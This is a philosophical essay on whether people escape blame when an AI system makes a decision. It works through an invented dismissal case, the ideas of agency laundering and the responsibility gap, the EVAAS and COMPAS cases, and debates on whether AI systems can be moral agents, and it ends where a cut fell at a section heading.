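# Moral Laundering: Is a Decision Less Blameworthy When an AI Makes It?

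## What does it mean to launder a decision through an AI?

Moral laundering means passing a decision through an AI system so that the people behind it are, or appear to be, less to blame for it. The name comes from money laundering, in which criminals pass illegal cash through an honest business so that it looks like ordinary income. Employers, schools and courts already use software to help decide whom to dismiss or how long to send someone to prison, and when one of those decisions goes wrong, the people who used the software can blame it. Philosophers disagree about whether that is ever a good excuse. Psychologists have run experiments on whether people accept it, and courts have begun to rule on whether an organisation can use it as a defence.

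Two invented cases illustrate the puzzle. Maria packs orders in a warehouse. Last year she missed nine shifts for hospital treatment, and she cleared every absence with her supervisor beforehand. At a firm called Alder, a manager named Tom sees the nine missed shifts in the attendance records, knows why she missed them, and dismisses her anyway as unreliable.

In a second version of the story, Maria works at a firm called Birch, which has bought an AI system that rates every worker's reliability each month and picks who to dismiss. The system has her whole file, including the hospital letters, and picks her because of the nine shifts. Ivo, who works in personnel, releases that month's dismissal letters in one batch without opening the files. The software company that built the system is the developer. Birch, which uses it for dismissals, is the deployer, and Ivo, who approves its output,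 is the operator.

Maria loses the same job for the same bad reason in both stories. At Alder she knows whom to be angry with. At Birch, Ivo tells her he didn't choose her, and his director tells her the firm bought the system to keep personal grudges out of dismissals. Both may be telling the truth, and nobody at the developer has ever heard of her.

Two questions about Birch are easy to confuse: who deserves blame, and whom people actually blame. A person who deserves blame is blameworthy whether or not anybody blames them. Maria might wrongly blame Ivo because his name is on the letter, and her colleagues might blame nobody even though the director deserves plenty of blame. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019), Rubel, Castro and Pham borrow the philosopher Marina Oshana's remark that resentment is appropriate because the person is responsible, and that being resented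 does not make someone responsible.

### A drunken captain and five uses of one word

Some of the confusion comes from the word "responsible". In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made up a story about a sea captain, which *Moral Responsibility* (Talbert, 2016) reprints, to show how many meanings the word has. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. There were rumours that he was insane, but doctors considered him responsible for his actions. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court held him responsible for the loss of life and property. Hart adds that he is also morally responsible for the deaths.

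When the captain points to the storms, he is talking about causal responsibility, which is being a cause of what happened. Talbert fills in the story so that a sober captain would have brought the ship through the storms and a drunk one would have got home in fair weather, so the drinking and the weather both caused the wreck. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, recommend a test from legal theory under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. By that test, the causes in the Birch case include the system's rating, Ivo's click, the director's purchase and the developer's choice to let absences count against people. Nobody can blame a storm, so being a cause can't be enough for blame.

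Role responsibility is the duty that comes with a position. A captain should look after the people aboard, and an employer should judge its staff fairly. Rubel and colleagues extend the idea to duties that everyone has, such as operating heavy machinery with care. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), summarising work by the philosopher Nicole Vincent, explains that every outcome has many causes, and role responsibility is what makes it legitimate to single out one agent among them. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can have a task but not a moral duty.

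The doctors were assessing the captain's capacity responsibility, meaning whether he could understand what he was doing, reason about it and control himself. In Talbert's example, a two-year-old who drops a phone and breaks it has caused the damage, but it would be silly to condemn her. It would make sense to condemn her seventeen-year-old brother for smashing it on purpose because he wanted a newer model, since he understands what he is doing and could have held back.

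On Rubel and colleagues' account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if they had a duty in the matter, helped cause the outcome, and had the capacity to know and govern what they were doing. That makes them answerable, meaning that others can fairly demand an explanation and a justification, and a good answer may clear them. To be blameworthy, they must also have fallen short. *Responsibility*, an encyclopedia entry by the philosopher Deborah G. Johnson, gives the example of a night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door, and a burglar walks in. Tom at Alder meets every condition for blame, since he had a duty to judge Maria fairly, knew about the hospital, and signed the letter.

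Liability, by contrast, is a legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. In Hart's text, the captain answers in court. Rubel and colleagues change the story so that his employer pays for the loss, which shows the difference better because the employer may have had no part in the drinking. Johnson gives the example of strict liability, under which a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even though it did everything possible to make the product safe. Vincent's example, as Philosophical Disquisitions reports it, is that an employer who wrongfully dismisses someone may owe damages, which could describe Maria's case. Maria might win compensation from Birch without anyone settling whether any person there deserves blame. She might also get nothing from Alder because she had no lawyer, but that wouldn't make Tom any less blameworthy.

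### The laundering argument

Somebody who wanted to defend everyone at Birch could put the case like this.

1. Only a moral agent can deserve blame.
2. The AI system is not a moral agent.
3. The AI system made the decision to dismiss Maria.
4. People deserve blame only for decisions that they control and whose results they can foresee.
5. So nobody deserves blame for the decision to dismiss Maria.

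A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can fairly hold responsible for what it does. The examples of the storm and the two-year-old support step 1. For step 2, the defender can cite the usual view among philosophers, which is that AI systems are not moral agents. Porter and colleagues list the reasons others have given for this view, including that AI systems lack sentience, consciousness or understanding. They add their own reason, which is that an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does.

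Step 3 relies on how people ordinarily talk. People who work with such systems do say that the system decided, and at Birch no human ever compared Maria with her colleagues and chose her. Porter and colleagues use the word more cautiously, calling a machine's output a "decision*" to distinguish it from a person's decision.

Step 4 has a long history. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds at the core of Hart's work an idea that goes back at least to Aristotle, that people are answerable for what they do if they can grasp the considerations that bear on the action and can direct their own behaviour. Those are general capacities, and the director of Birch surely has both. The laundering argument needs conditions that apply to a single event, closer to those of Porter and colleagues, who require that the person could in practice have chosen not to cause the event and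 could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. The defender thinks that no person at Birch controlled or foresaw the decision, because the system made it. The director did not know Maria's name. Ivo never opened her file. The developer's engineers had never visited the warehouse and could not have predicted whom the system would pick there.

If all this holds, Maria's dismissal leaves what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which blame seems fitting although nobody meets the conditions for deserving it. This conclusion is only about who deserves blame, so it would hold even if everyone in the warehouse blamed the director. The argument would then imply that they were all being unfair.

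The conclusion is still strange. Tom's dismissal of Maria was blameworthy, and it would mean that Birch had removed the blame from an identical dismissal by buying software.

### Blame that disappears and blame that somebody hides

Perhaps, though, all the blame in Birch is still there and the software only makes it hard to find. This more suspicious reading differs from the laundering argument over what Maria would find if she learned everything, including the sales pitch, the settings, and the minutes of the meeting at which the director agreed that absences should count whatever their cause. The laundering argument implies that she would still find no one who deserves blame, so "the system decided" would be a true excuse. On the suspicious reading, she could name the people to blame, and the excuse would be a cover story even if the person giving it half believed it.

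Agency laundering, the term that Rubel and colleagues introduced, belongs to the suspicious reading. It means obscuring one's own responsibility by giving a process, person or system a part in the decision. They set five conditions, all of which must hold. In plain words:

1. Someone is morally responsible for a certain area of decisions.
2. They see to it that some process, person or system helps to bring about what happens in that area.
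3. They credit it, openly or by implication, with qualities that matter morally, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. In doing so they obscure how far they themselves brought about the result.
5. Because of that, they fail to account properly for things that are theirs to account for.

The first condition is easier to meet than it looks because it concerns an area of responsibility rather than a particular event. Rubel and colleagues only need to show that the director is responsible for how Birch dismisses people, not that the director was to blame for picking Maria, and it is hard to see who else would be responsible for dismissals.

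Their first example, which doesn't involve a computer, is about the chair of a university department who controls the curriculum and wants to abolish phlogiston studies (phlogiston is a substance that chemists once believed in). She could do it herself, but the phlogiston scholars would be furious. So she hands the question to a committee and fills it with people she knows want the subject gone. When people complain, she says the committee made the decision.

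Rubel and colleagues are willing to grant that abolishing phlogiston studies is an excellent idea. They think the chair acted wrongly because she misled her department about how it reached the decision and, worse, kept its members from questioning her real reasons. The department will ask why she delegated the decision, which she can answer, but it won't know to ask why she engineered the result. On this account, responsibility consists in being open to such questions, so she has undermined responsibility itself.

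Another chair sets up a committee for a different reason. She also thinks phlogiston studies should go, and she also knows that any full committee will vote against it because the subject has so few supporters. But she sets up the committee because she believes that departments should govern themselves democratically. She meets the first three conditions and plausibly the fourth, since the committee draws attention away from her part in raising the question, but she doesn't meet the fifth. Her colleagues rightly think that she has to explain only why she formed a committee.

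The two chairs might look the same to an outsider, since in both cases a committee sits, votes as expected, and is said by the chair to have decided. They differ in what they were actually trying to do, and so in what they owed an explanation for. This makes the concept clear in theory but hard to apply, because outsiders will seldom have good evidence about anyone's reasons. The Birch case has the same two versions. A director who sincerely thought that software would treat staff more evenly than managers do, and who says so and answers questions about it, resembles the democratic chair, even if the software turns out to be bad. A director who chose this product because it would get rid of people with long medical absences, and who now praises its neutrality, is laundering the decision.

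### A school district and a court

Rubel and colleagues apply the conditions to two real cases and reach opposite verdicts. In 2012 the Houston Independent School District in Texas set out to improve teaching by dismissing its least effective teachers. It measured them with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that uses pupils' results on yearly standardised tests to estimate each teacher's contribution. EVAAS is a statistical model, not an advanced AI, but the concept of laundering can apply to it, as it can to a committee. In the first three years, between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left the district. Some of them sued, and in 2017 a federal district court sided with them on their due process claim.

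The teachers could not check their scores because the company kept its method secret. They also could not get mistakes corrected. The district explained in an FAQ that redoing one teacher's score would require paying for a new analysis of the entire district, which might change everyone else's results.

The district clearly met the first two conditions, since it was the employer and the scores helped determine who lost their jobs. It met the third by vouching for EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that this claim is irrelevant even if it is true, because pupils' progress is different from one teacher's contribution to it. They cite a 2014 statement by the American Statistical Association that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such test scores, and that rankings of this kind are unstable even in the best conditions. By emphasizing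 what EVAAS did measure, the district obscured its own choice to dismiss teachers over something largely outside their control (the fourth condition). It also gave them a faulty account of why they had lost their jobs (the fifth), because it told them they were ineffective, which the scores could not establish.

The fourth condition fits Houston less well than it fits the chair, who hid the fact that she had arranged the outcome. The district adopted EVAAS openly and defended it in court, so a sceptic could say that it was publicly offering a bad justification, which is a more ordinary fault. The fifth condition fits Houston better. The district did not answer a teacher who asked "why me?", because it gave a number that nobody would explain or correct.

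The other case is the criminal sentencing of Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting. A court-ordered presentence report included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS rated Loomis at high risk of both reoffending and violent reoffending. The judge referred to the scores and gave him a sentence in the maximum range, although the tool's developer, Northpointe, had made clear that it was not for use in sentencing.

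Rubel and colleagues conclude that this was not agency laundering, though it sounds like a worse case than Houston. They rely on the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision upholding the sentence. The trial judge had explained that other, independent factors supported the result, among them Loomis's admitted conduct and his behaviour under earlier supervision, so the scores had not determined it. The court also ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, that they must weigh all the relevant factors, and that any report including the scores must carry warnings about their limits. Under these rules, a judge cannot say that the tool decided. Had the trial judge written only that he agreed with COMPAS, Rubel and colleagues would have called that laundering, even if he had thought the matter through in private.

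This verdict has two problems. The first is that a judge who has already seen a "high risk" score may easily find independent reasons for a long sentence. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the judge would then be hiding the tool's influence, not his own. That is true, but the defendant would still not know why he got his sentence. The second is that the five conditions concern whether the trial judge gave a proper account, while much of the evidence that he did comes from a higher court's instructions to judges in later cases. Loomis is therefore more useful as an example of how an institution can make laundering difficult, by leaving a named person responsible for giving reasons, than as proof that no laundering took place at the sentencing.

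### Neighbouring ideas, and a doubt about the word

Rubel and colleagues think their definition of laundering leaves room for people who do it by accident, though they are unsure how much such cases matter. Johnston (2023), in *The Algorithm Decides*, thinks they deserve more attention. An organisation that wants to be helpful may explain an opaque system in simple, human terms and end up telling people that the algorithm decides, as Ivo could in a friendly phone call to Maria. Even when well meant, this explanation makes it harder for the people affected to seek redress, because it attributes the decision to something that cannot be held accountable.

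"Moral outsourcing" is a looser term for much the same thing. The data scientist Rumman Chowdhury coined it for the tendency to blame technology for harm instead of the people who make or use it, as when workers blame machines for taking jobs rather than the companies that installed them. Anyone can do that, including bystanders, so the term mostly describes whom people blame, whereas agency laundering is a wrong that only a responsible party can commit. Laundering also requires more than blaming the computer. If Ivo only says "the computer did it," he has denied responsibility, and Maria can dispute the denial. To launder his agency, he would have to arrange things so that she does not think to raise the question with the right person.

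Rubel and colleagues defend the term "laundering" against the objection that it is a metaphor that adds nothing to what was already known about responsibility. They answer that it is no more of a metaphor than "money laundering" is. Criminals obscure where money came from by mixing it with honest takings, and people can obscure where a decision came from by mixing their own actions with a technology or a bureaucracy. This defends the word, but their other answer gives the idea more support. They say it can distinguish cases that look similar. The ride-hailing company Uber has encouraged drivers to keep working by reminding them that they are close to an earnings goal. It has been open about this, and Rubel and colleagues see no laundering in it, though it may be wrong in other ways. Uber has also told drivers to expect higher "surge" fares at certain times. Enough drivers then turn up to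 make the surge disappear, and the company's former chief executive attributed the price to the market. They argue that this is laundering, because Uber set up the pay system and sent the message that helped to make its own prediction false.

Rubel and colleagues also use the concept to argue that pleading a responsibility gap can itself be a way of laundering. They take an example from Andreas Matthias, the philosopher who described the responsibility gap in 2004. A toy robot injures a child while learning its way around a new home, and Matthias worries that nobody controlled what the robot had learned to do. Rubel and colleagues add that the manufacturer sold the toy without fully testing whether it could knock a toddler over. The manufacturer had a duty not to sell dangerous toys, it put the robot into people's homes, and it implied that the robot was safe by selling it as a toy. So far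 it has hidden nothing. But if it then pleads a responsibility gap, saying that machine learning is opaque and that no one could have anticipated the injury, it obscures its own part in the harm and so meets the fourth condition.

They leave open whether real gaps exist, because their point does not depend on the answer. The manufacturer may be telling the truth when it says it could not predict the robot's movements, but it knew it was selling a robot it had not fully tested. Porter and colleagues similarly warn about companies that hide behind the complexity and independence of their systems, and they treat any talk of transferring moral responsibility to a machine as illegitimate. Birch's director could truthfully tell Maria that nobody at the firm can explain her score, but Maria could still ask why the firm lets such a score decide who keeps a job.

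## Can the AI itself be to blame?

If the system at Birch could deserve blame, the laundering argument would fail, because Maria's dismissal would have a culprit. Step 2 of the argument, that the AI is not a moral agent, rules this out. Philosophers who accept step 2 give different reasons for it, some of which depend on what software could do when they were writing. Experiments in which people blame machines, such as those reviewed in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), can't show whether machines deserve blame, because people may blame something that doesn't deserve it.

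### Intention, consciousness and feeling

Deborah Johnson, whose encyclopedia entry supplied the example of the night guard, thinks that computers lack intentions of their own. Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), starts from five conditions that philosophers commonly place on action. There must be an agent with beliefs, desires and an intention to act. The agent must do something outwardly, the inner states must cause it, it must have an effect on the world, and the effect must fall on someone who can be harmed or helped. She thinks a computer can meet the last four. At Birch, changes inside the system put a name on a list, and Maria lost her job. The trouble lies with the intention:

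1. Behaviour is an action, and so open to moral judgement, only if an intention to act is among its causes.
2. An intention to act comes from the agent's freedom.
3. Computers have no mental states, and even if someone counted their inner states as mental, none of them would be an intention that came from freedom.
4. So computers are not moral agents.

To illustrate the second premise, Johnson imagines two men, John and Jack, with the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. John shoots her, but Jack does not. Only John formed an intention to act, and Johnson traces this to John's freedom.

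She considers the objection that some programs learn and then behave in ways their programmers can't follow, so they might be free in some sense too. She replies that nobody can know whether a machine's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters. That is a reason for doubt, but she draws the much stronger conclusion that computers can never be moral agents. Many philosophers would also reject her picture of freedom as something mysterious that causes can't explain. Compatibilists think a person can act freely even if earlier causes settled what they would do, as long as they acted for their own reasons.

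Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009), puts the weight on consciousness instead:

1. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong.
2. Both abilities presuppose consciousness.
3. So an artificial system can be a moral agent only if it can be conscious.

For Himma, knowing right from wrong includes having moral concepts, grasping basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. His example is recognising that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to a person. Current language models get cases like that right, at least in what they write, so the argument depends on the second premise. Himma supports it by saying that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. Many people will agree, but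 anyone who doubts that a moral agent must be conscious will want to know exactly what an agent without consciousness lacks.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, has an answer. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that behaves just like a person but has no inner experience. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends without ever feeling pity or guilt. Véliz thinks that such a being could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms resemble it:

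1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Acting for a moral reason means acting on something that matters to you.
3. Nothing can matter to a being that feels neither pleasure nor pain.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She admits that she can't prove that algorithms don't feel, but says that she can't prove it of rocks either, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that algorithms do. Psychopaths feel pain and yet, on some accounts, are not full moral agents. Véliz replies that feeling is necessary for moral agency but may not be enough for it.

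Véliz combines this argument with claims about what algorithms can do, several of which are now out of date. She wrote that people can program an algorithm but can't persuade it with good reasons, and that an algorithm can't assess the objective it serves. People now instruct language models in ordinary words, and a model will often change its plan when a user points out a flaw in it, or decline a task as harmful. Sekatskaya (2026) points out in *Against Coercion* that even a model's safety rules are not fixed limits in its code. The model has to interpret them and weigh them against other things. This doesn't refute the five steps above, which concern feeling rather than performance, but "you can only program it" is no longer a good reason to accept them.

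### Agency without feeling

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies to Himma and Véliz by imagining a robot with every capacity except consciousness and asking which part of moral agency it would lack. The candidates are action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

Action needs beliefs and desires, but these often come without any feeling. Someone packing a passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country without having any experience of believing it. Moral concepts seem harder to have without feeling, because pain is one of them. Semler grants that the robot could not know what pain is like. It could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler thinks this is enough to work out one's obligations. People can also understand why it is wrong to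 hurt an octopus, although nobody can imagine what an octopus feels.

Véliz can reply to the last example that everyone who understands the octopus has felt some pain and can build on it. Semler accepts that all the people in such examples are conscious and that nothing yet exists with moral understanding but no consciousness, so the claim that such a thing could exist is partly speculative. Semler concludes more modestly that the burden of proof has shifted to those who insist on consciousness. That seems fair. Véliz's third premise now needs an argument, but doubting it falls well short of showing that any actual system is a moral agent. Semler says that simple chatbots are not moral agents and that genuine artificial ones are still a long way off. The system at Birch has no concept of unfairness, so it fails both Semler's test and Véliz's.

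Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had proposed a much less demanding test for agency in 2004, in a defence of what they called "mind-less morality". They count something as an agent if it is interactive (its state changes in response to its surroundings), autonomous (it can also change state without being prompted) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, meaning which of its features an observer chooses to describe. If the Birch system takes in attendance records, runs by itself every month and adjusts its own weightings as new records arrive, it plausibly qualifies when someone describes it by its inputs and outputs.

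Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. As Véliz quotes them, an agent is accountable for a good or evil act if it "is the source of" it, but to be responsible it must also have the right intentional states. "Accountable" here is much weaker than "answerable", since a thing can cause harm without being able to explain itself to anyone. Véliz objects that tornadoes also operate without human help. More importantly, she thinks that calling something a moral agent already implies that it can deserve praise or blame.

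Much of this disagreement is about what "moral agent" means. In the laundering argument, a moral agent is a being that others can fairly hold responsible, and Floridi and Sanders do not need to claim that this is true of their mindless agents. Someone defending the people at Birch could accept everything Floridi and Sanders say, including that the system is the source of an evil, and still hold that nobody is to blame for it.

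Corporations are a stronger objection to Himma and Véliz. A company has no feelings of its own, yet Maria can say that Birch treated her badly without meaning any one person there, and several philosophers of group agency hold that a corporation can be a moral agent in its own right. If they are right, something can be blameworthy without being a single conscious mind. But Semler concedes that corporations do contain consciousness, through their members. Birch's directors can read Maria's letter, feel ashamed and change the rule about absences, whereas its software has no members who could do this for it. If we count Ivo, the director and the firm's procedures as parts of the system along with the software, that larger system is just Birch. The comparison may therefore support blaming the firm as well as the people in it, but it doesn't support blaming the software.

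### Do language models respond to reasons?

Suppose Birch replaces its rating system with an agent built on a language model. The agent reads every worker's file, writes a paragraph defending its choice and answers questions about it. This agent is a much more promising candidate for blame. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) divides the current literature on such systems into accommodating and sceptical views. On accommodating views, a complex enough system could have the capacities that moral agency requires. On sceptical views, today's systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

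Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University, takes an accommodating view of AI agency. According to Neuroscience News, he finds that agents built on language models meet three conditions of free will: they pursue goals, make genuine choices and control what they do. He studied Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and an imaginary killer drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. This free will is "functional", meaning it depends on how a system works, not on what it feels. Meeting the three conditions would make the Birch agent an agent of some kind, but it wouldn't show that the agent understands right and wrong, since playing Minecraft doesn't require that.

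Sekatskaya argues that current reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, already show weak responsiveness to reasons. As a functionalist, she holds that a belief or thought is whatever plays the right causal role, whether in a brain or a computer. She cites Gurnee and colleagues, who in 2026 found a kind of internal workspace in the Claude models. Multi-step problems pass through this workspace before the model produces any text, and what happens there affects what the model writes. Sekatskaya takes this to be the functional equivalent of deliberation.

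Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, disagrees, arguing that only a being with commitments can be morally responsible. Such a being must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to treat its actions as its own. A thermometer reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Keshet puts language models in the same class. A model computes probabilities for the next token (a word or part of one) and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. He attributes this variation to chance rather than choice. He also thinks that a reasoning model that generates several lines of argument and keeps the most common one has not weighed them as reasons.

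His description of the machinery doesn't prove as much as he wants, because it mostly fits the stage of training in which a model learns to predict human text. He says that models don't sample during training, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and the training strengthens those that score well. Sekatskaya makes a more basic objection, that critics of this kind confuse the goal of the training with whatever mechanism the model has developed to reach it. A complete account of someone's neurons wouldn't mention deliberation either, even though people do deliberate.

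Keshet is more convincing about commitment. If Ivo put Maria's file to the new agent ten times, and it argued for dismissing her seven times and for keeping her three times, equally fluently each time, it would be hard to say which view was the agent's own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. It concludes that they lack moral competence in the strong sense, which includes motivation and concern for others. Sekatskaya calls today's models "emergent agents" and reserves free intentional action for future systems that persist over time and have stable personalities. She and Keshet therefore disagree less than they seem to, at least about the systems that exist now.

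It is difficult to test whether an AI responds to moral reasons. Semler divides this responsiveness into noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as counting for or against an action, and being able to act differently if the facts were different. Ivo could check the last by removing the hospital letters from Maria's file and seeing whether the agent's choice changes. If it did, he would know that the letters made a difference, but not that the agent treated them as a moral reason. The paragraph in which the agent defends its choice would not settle this. *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, a forum post, points out that being able to give reasons used to go together with being fit to be held responsible, so nobody had cause to separate them, but language models can now give reasons whether or not they are fit to be held responsible. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and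 Responsible AI* adds that it isn't clear how to identify the mechanism behind an AI's action, let alone judge whether that mechanism is sensitive enough to reasons.

### What blaming an AI could achieve

People blame each other partly because blame can hurt the person blamed, draw out an explanation or an apology, and make that person behave better.

Himma and Véliz doubt that blame could hurt an AI. Véliz says that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing freedom doesn't punish something that doesn't value it. The argument assumes that the system feels nothing, and it concerns the purpose of blame more than who deserves it. Semler grants that some forms of praise would be inappropriate for an agent that can't enjoy them, but thinks the agent could still deserve the praise.

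An explanation is easier to get. Under the account of answerability in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), blame arises only if the answer fails. The new agent at Birch would answer Maria at any hour and at any length, but it is less clear what she could do with the answer. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory, argues that chatbots are not full partners in a moral argument because they adapt to what users tell them but don't reflect on their own norms and revise them. The agent might apologize to Maria and still dismiss someone else for hospital absences the following month.

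Alrawashdeh (2023) points out in *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* that it can help someone who has suffered serious harm to look the wrongdoer in the eye and say "you have wronged me". She thinks saying this to a computer is nearly as absurd as accusing a heart attack of violating a person's right to life.

Correction is the function of blame that best fits an AI. Developers can retrain a model, Birch can rewrite its instructions, and an agent that keeps a memory between tasks might apply Ivo's objection to the next batch of dismissals. But people also correct a car that pulls to the left, without blaming the car. Criticism is worthwhile if it may improve the agent, but that doesn't settle whether the agent was at fault.

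In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community grants for practical purposes and can divide as it likes. A community could therefore make an AI subject to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. They draw on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay those it has harmed, because its owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. They imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it caused harm, a court could seize its money or "arrest" its software, provided that the AI had a stable identity, such as an entry in a register, by which the court could find it.

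This proposal is about liability and doesn't imply that the AI deserves blame, just as nobody supposes that an arrested ship deserved to be arrested. It makes most sense for an AI that has no owner or whose owner can't be traced, but Birch's system has an owner who can be found. Giving that system the legal personality it now lacks could even make things worse, if it let Birch send Maria to claim her compensation from software with no money.

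### Why neither answer clears the people

A slogan often quoted in these discussions begins "A computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. It is usually attributed to a 1979 IBM training manual. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), an article on IBM's website, opens with the slogan and this attribution, but doesn't give the manual's title, a page number or an image of it. The article shows that IBM is willing to publish the line under its own name, but it doesn't prove that the manual existed.

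The slogan starts from nearly the same premise as the laundering argument but leads to the opposite conclusion. In the laundering argument, the fact that a machine can't deserve blame helps to show that nobody does. According to the slogan, a machine shouldn't be allowed to decide because nobody can hold it to account, so a manager who lets it decide anyway has already done something questionable.

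So far, the logic supports the slogan, because steps 1 and 2 of the laundering argument establish only that the system is not to blame. To conclude that nobody is to blame, the argument needs step 3, that the system made the decision, in a sense that leaves the people involved with no part in it. That is hard to reconcile with step 2. If the system is not an agent, it "decided" on Maria only in the thin sense in which a landmine "decides" to explode, an example Johnson uses. When a child steps on a mine years after a battle, nobody meant to kill that child, but the mine was there, and behaved as it did, because of what its designer and the soldiers intended. She says the same of a program that breaks into computers and learns better ways to do it. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly what it does, but she thinks this shows only that they took a risk.

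Alrawashdeh's distinction between original and derivative decisions also helps here. A hospital nurse follows triage guidelines that place a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and the woman has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, whoever wrote them is responsible, because they made the original decision and the nurse's was derived from it. At Birch, the director agreed that absences should count whatever their cause, and the system applied that rule to Maria. Alrawashdeh worries that if computers made original decisions, there would be no one to hold responsible, but somebody would still have chosen to let the computers make them.

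Even if an AI is not a moral agent, it doesn't automatically follow that a person is to blame for its decision. Lightning is not a moral agent, and usually no person is to blame for the damage it causes. Keshet concludes that responsibility remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions, and Véliz concludes that people are fully responsible for the tools they make and use. But to show that the director is to blame, one has to show what duty the director failed to meet, and that requires addressing step 4 of the laundering argument, on control and foresight.

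Suppose the sceptics are wrong and the new agent at Birch is a moral agent. That would excuse the people involved less than they might hope. Imagine that Birch had instead hired a human consultant, Petra, who read the hospital letters and picked Maria anyway, applying the director's rule. Petra is to blame, but her guilt does not reduce the director's. If two thieves steal a safe together, each is guilty of the whole theft. Compensation is different because the total is fixed, so every pound Petra pays Maria is a pound Birch doesn't have to pay. It is easy to make the mistake of thinking about blame in the same way.

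Véliz warns that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who designed and deployed them will escape blame, and others will become more reckless. This is a good reason to be careful about how people talk about algorithms, but it can't show that algorithms are not agents, because a true belief may have bad effects. Her warning is also a prediction about whom people will blame.

Another agent's involvement can lessen a person's blame. If Petra had hidden the hospital letters, the director might have had a real excuse. But the excuse would be that the director didn't know about them and had no reason to ask, and it would be just as good if a filing error had hidden them.

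## Does a machine's decision leave nobody responsible?

Everyone involved with the AI at Birch could try a similar excuse, using step 4 of the laundering argument. Matthias made the best-known case for that step in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where he argued that machines that learn are beyond the control of the people who build and use them.

### Machines that change their own rules

On Matthias's account, people are responsible for what they do only if they have control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers this control to the user by explaining what the machine will do, usually in a manual. A candle needs no manual because everyone knows how candles behave. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is therefore responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.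 Sometimes nobody is responsible. A NASA technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute radio delay, may lose it in a hole without being at fault, and society then bears the cost.

Matthias thinks that learning machines make such cases common. He imagines lifts in a tall office building that learn from the traffic by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible. It still could not have predicted this particular wait, because the lifts had changed their own settings since it installed them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

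1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while in use, in response to surroundings that nobody fully controls.
3. So neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control its particular actions well enough.
4. So it would be unjust to hold them responsible for those actions.

Matthias thinks ordinary remedies don't help much. A programmer can't remove every error from a machine that learns by making errors. Human supervision often defeats the machine's purpose, as it would for a program meant to detect lung cancer where no pathologist is available. He also thinks society won't give up such machines, so it will have to live with the gap or find new ways to deal with it.

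The second premise applies to fewer systems than people often suppose. Many AI systems do most of their learning before deployment, and they are hard to predict because nobody can read their reasoning off the millions or billions of numbers inside them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) note in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the debate has therefore moved from learning to opacity and complexity. The argument still works after that change, because an opaque machine's behaviour is also hard to foresee.

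A more serious weakness appears in one of Matthias's footnotes. He allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type without properly advertising the dangers, but he calls this "a different point". It may be the main point for Maria, because she can blame the director for putting the system in charge of dismissals even if nobody could have predicted that it would pick her.

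### A war crime without a criminal

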